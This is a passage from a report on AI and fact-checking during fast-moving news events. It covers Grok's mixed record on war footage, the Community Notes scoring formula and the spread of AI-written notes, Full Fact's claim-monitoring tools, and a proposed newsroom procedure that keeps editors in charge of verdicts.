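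Grok may also draw effort away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch on X. This comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### Grok during particular events

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that users tagged Grok 353 times under the post and received 312 replies. The replies contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.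 Grok began citing the note about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times to reject the video, but still sometimes called the footage real.

Grok apparently generated a new answer for each request. A system with one queue entry per claim could instead give everyone the same verdict and correct it in one place. But a wrong verdict would also reach everyone, so a person should check any claim that hundreds of people ask about.

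In another case, Grok accepted a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, whose reports of the conflict were accurate but did not show that the video was real. By contrast, DFRLab examined more than 170 Grok replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

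Grok also gave correct answers during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated this finding to users. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, reports in its review *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* that Grok mentioned Factnameh 3 times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages.

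The review cannot establish Grok's accuracy rate because it covers only replies that mention Factnameh, which leaves out any wrong answers Grok gave after overlooking a fact-check. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. It also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI services use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Those organisations may be keeping their own corrections out of chatbots' answers.

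Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, reports that Grok gave users false information about several breaking stories, including US strikes on Iran, the killing of Alex Pretti and the attack at Bondi Beach. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, but says that many "is this true?" requests about a post are a good sign that it needs checking. Fact-checkers can use these requests to help decide which posts to check first, but this method will miss rumours that people believe without question, such as the report of ten shots in Ferguson.

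### How Community Notes works

Community Notes relies on agreement between people who usually disagree:

1. A contributor proposes a short note explaining what is wrong with a post or missing from it. At first only other contributors can see the note.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. A program estimates how much of the note's support comes from raters who simply share its point of view.
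4. X displays the note to everyone if enough support remains. This status can change for two weeks after the note's creation, and then X locks it.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main formula for the third step. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is the rater's general generosity, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program learns all these numbers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. If only raters on one side like a note, the viewpoint term f_u f_n explains most of their support and i_n stays low. If raters on both sides like it, shared viewpoints cannot explain the support and i_n rises. To appear in public, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and must pass several other tests.

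The formula also pulls the score towards zero when a note has few ratings. With k ratings, the score is about

r̄ × k/(k + 9),

where r̄ is the average support per rating after subtracting the other terms. A note with r̄ = 0.6 scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 18. If r̄ is 0.5, it needs 36. This rule makes it harder for a few allies to push a note through, but it also delays good notes when an event has just begun.

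Laprevotte reports that X displays about 9% of Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, measured the time from when a note was written to its first rating outcome. The median was about 6 hours, but the mean was 21 to 22 hours because some notes waited for days.

Such delays can make a note out of date before anyone sees it. Suppose that at 11:35 on the first day, a contributor at Norvik wrote a note saying the dam was intact. After the median wait, the note would appear at about 17:35, while it was still correct. With a 21-hour wait, it would appear at 08:35 the next day, after the dam had been breached.

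### What AI-written notes change

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes on X. X supplies these programs with posts that users have flagged or questioned, and people still rate the proposed notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes the largest of these programs, Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team. It predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, drafts notes with two versions of Grok, filters out weak drafts and deletes notes that raters seem unlikely to approve.

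AI's share of displayed notes has grown quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported a share of 5% to 10% in autumn 2025. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, Community Writer alone wrote 52%. The daily number of displayed notes, from people and AI together, was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier.

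The gain in speed is smaller. When Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. But the median post was already about three hours old when it reached even the broadest of X's feeds for AI writers. In the R Street Institute's data, which end in March 2026, AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a rating outcome, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

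X displayed AI notes more often than human notes in one comparison and less often in another. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, but AI writers mostly worked on posts that users had already flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. The AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

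Li and Bakker compared individual ratings and found that the AI notes did better with left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral raters. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a common problem in breaking news. Raters judge helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy.

A draft can also do harm before anyone approves it. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. CJR also found that raters had rejected AI drafts that treated Donald Trump as a former president.

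### Why rating is still the bottleneck

AI can write more notes, but people still need to read and rate each one. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings, the minimum a note needs in practice to be displayed. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test except the score. About a third of them would pass that test too if further ratings resembled the existing ones. But 44.3% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

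Some of this effort goes to unnecessary notes. In R Street Institute's data, raters who found an AI note unhelpful chose "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time. Some of these notes corrected jokes as if they were serious claims.

Community Writer saves ratings by deleting weak notes early, sometimes after only three or four ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52% of displayed notes with 22% of all ratings. Early deletion could remove correct notes in the first minutes of an event, when raters may still believe the rumour and rate those notes poorly.

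Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger on several measures than those of notes that X displayed earlier. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 displayed notes, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's method displayed. But notes that both methods displayed appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner under the rule, and even a better formula can't display a note until people have rated it.

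### Newsroom tools: Full Fact

Full Fact uses AI mainly to decide which claims its journalists should look at. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), its software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, from newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and parliamentary records. The software labels each claim by topic and type, identifies who made it and scores how much it deserves checking. Its filters reduce hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, partly by removing predictions, which nobody can verify yet (Full Fact describes these steps on its page about the software).

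The software also looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. The first version compared only the meaning of sentences and often confused different people or places, so the team added a component that recognises names. During debates and other live events, the software produces a transcript and alerts staff when a speaker repeats a checked claim. In one example from Full Fact's *After we fact check*, the tools detected that Helen Morgan, a member of Parliament, had confused figures for NHS waiting lists. Morgan made a correction after staff asked for one.

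Human fact-checkers do the rest: they decide whether to investigate, find the original source, give the person who made the claim a chance to respond, and write the article. Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* states that at least two senior colleagues review every fact-check. Full Fact never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it considers no model reliable enough to answer. It does ask models who is claiming what in an article and whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text contains the answers.

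More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which suggests that journalists find them useful. However, Full Fact sells licences for the software, and its evidence is mostly successful examples. It gives no figures for missed claims, false alerts or hours saved.

According to Full Fact's *Feedback and corrections*, staff mark each change on the article and announce major changes on the channels that carried the original. For serious errors, they also explain what went wrong. Full Fact publishes an overview of its corrections so outsiders can look for patterns.

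### An operating procedure for a major event

Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University, whom Glauser interviewed, suggests that AI systems could refer breaking news to human fact-checkers. The procedure below is an untested proposal for how a newsroom or platform that runs its own system could do that.

First, the team names a duty editor and a second editor for each shift. It also freezes the model version and the prompts, so that nobody changes the system during the event without a record. The software and the editors then have different powers:

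| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Answer "not enough evidence" | The software |
| Repeat a verdict that an editor approved during this event, for the same claim and time | The software |
| Publish "supported" or "refuted" for a new claim | The duty editor |
| Publish either verdict when a mistake could endanger or defame someone | Both editors |
| Hold a verdict, or withdraw it to "not enough evidence" | The software or anyone on the shift |
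| Reverse a published verdict | Both editors |
| Switch off automatic answers | Anyone on the shift |

At Norvik, the software could make the 05:50 withdrawal by itself and call the duty editor, but only the editors could change the verdict to "supported".

Both editors should approve verdicts about evacuations, medical advice, deaths, the identity of an attacker and accusations against a named person. The duty editor should closely check pictures, videos and accounts that appear official, because Grok made mistakes with all of these in June 2025. If both editors spend ten minutes on each dangerous claim, they can settle six an hour. The rest stay at "not enough evidence", with the most dangerous first in the queue.

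Fixed intervals are not enough for rechecking. Community Writer reconsiders a note one hour and three hours after proposing it, unless X has already displayed it. On that schedule, a first answer at 09:05 would lead to rechecks at 10:05 and 12:05, and the second would find the dam authority's statement 35 minutes late. Monitoring the authority's page for changes avoids that delay. The editors can use an hourly review to find problems that the software misses:

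| Check every hour | What to do about a problem |
|---|---|
| Ask about the ten most requested claims in three different wordings | Hold any claim that gets more than one verdict |
| Compare the saved evidence for each verdict with the current page | Withdraw the verdict if the deciding passage has changed |
| Count searches that failed or returned nothing | Switch off automatic answers if the search tool is down |
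| Count the claims waiting for an editor and note the longest wait | Call in another editor |
| Look for surges of "is this true?" requests | Move the claim up the queue |
| Compare the views of the claim with the views of the verdict | Publish the verdict where more people will see it |
| Search for screenshots of unapproved drafts | State publicly that the draft was not a verdict |

The last check is easier if every draft carries an "unapproved" mark that shows in screenshots. Keeping drafts out of public view is even better.

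The duty editor logs each hold, withdrawal and correction with the time, the reason and the evidence. After the event, someone who did not work the shift reviews the log. The reviewer also checks a sample of verdicts that nobody questioned, because the log omits errors that nobody noticed.
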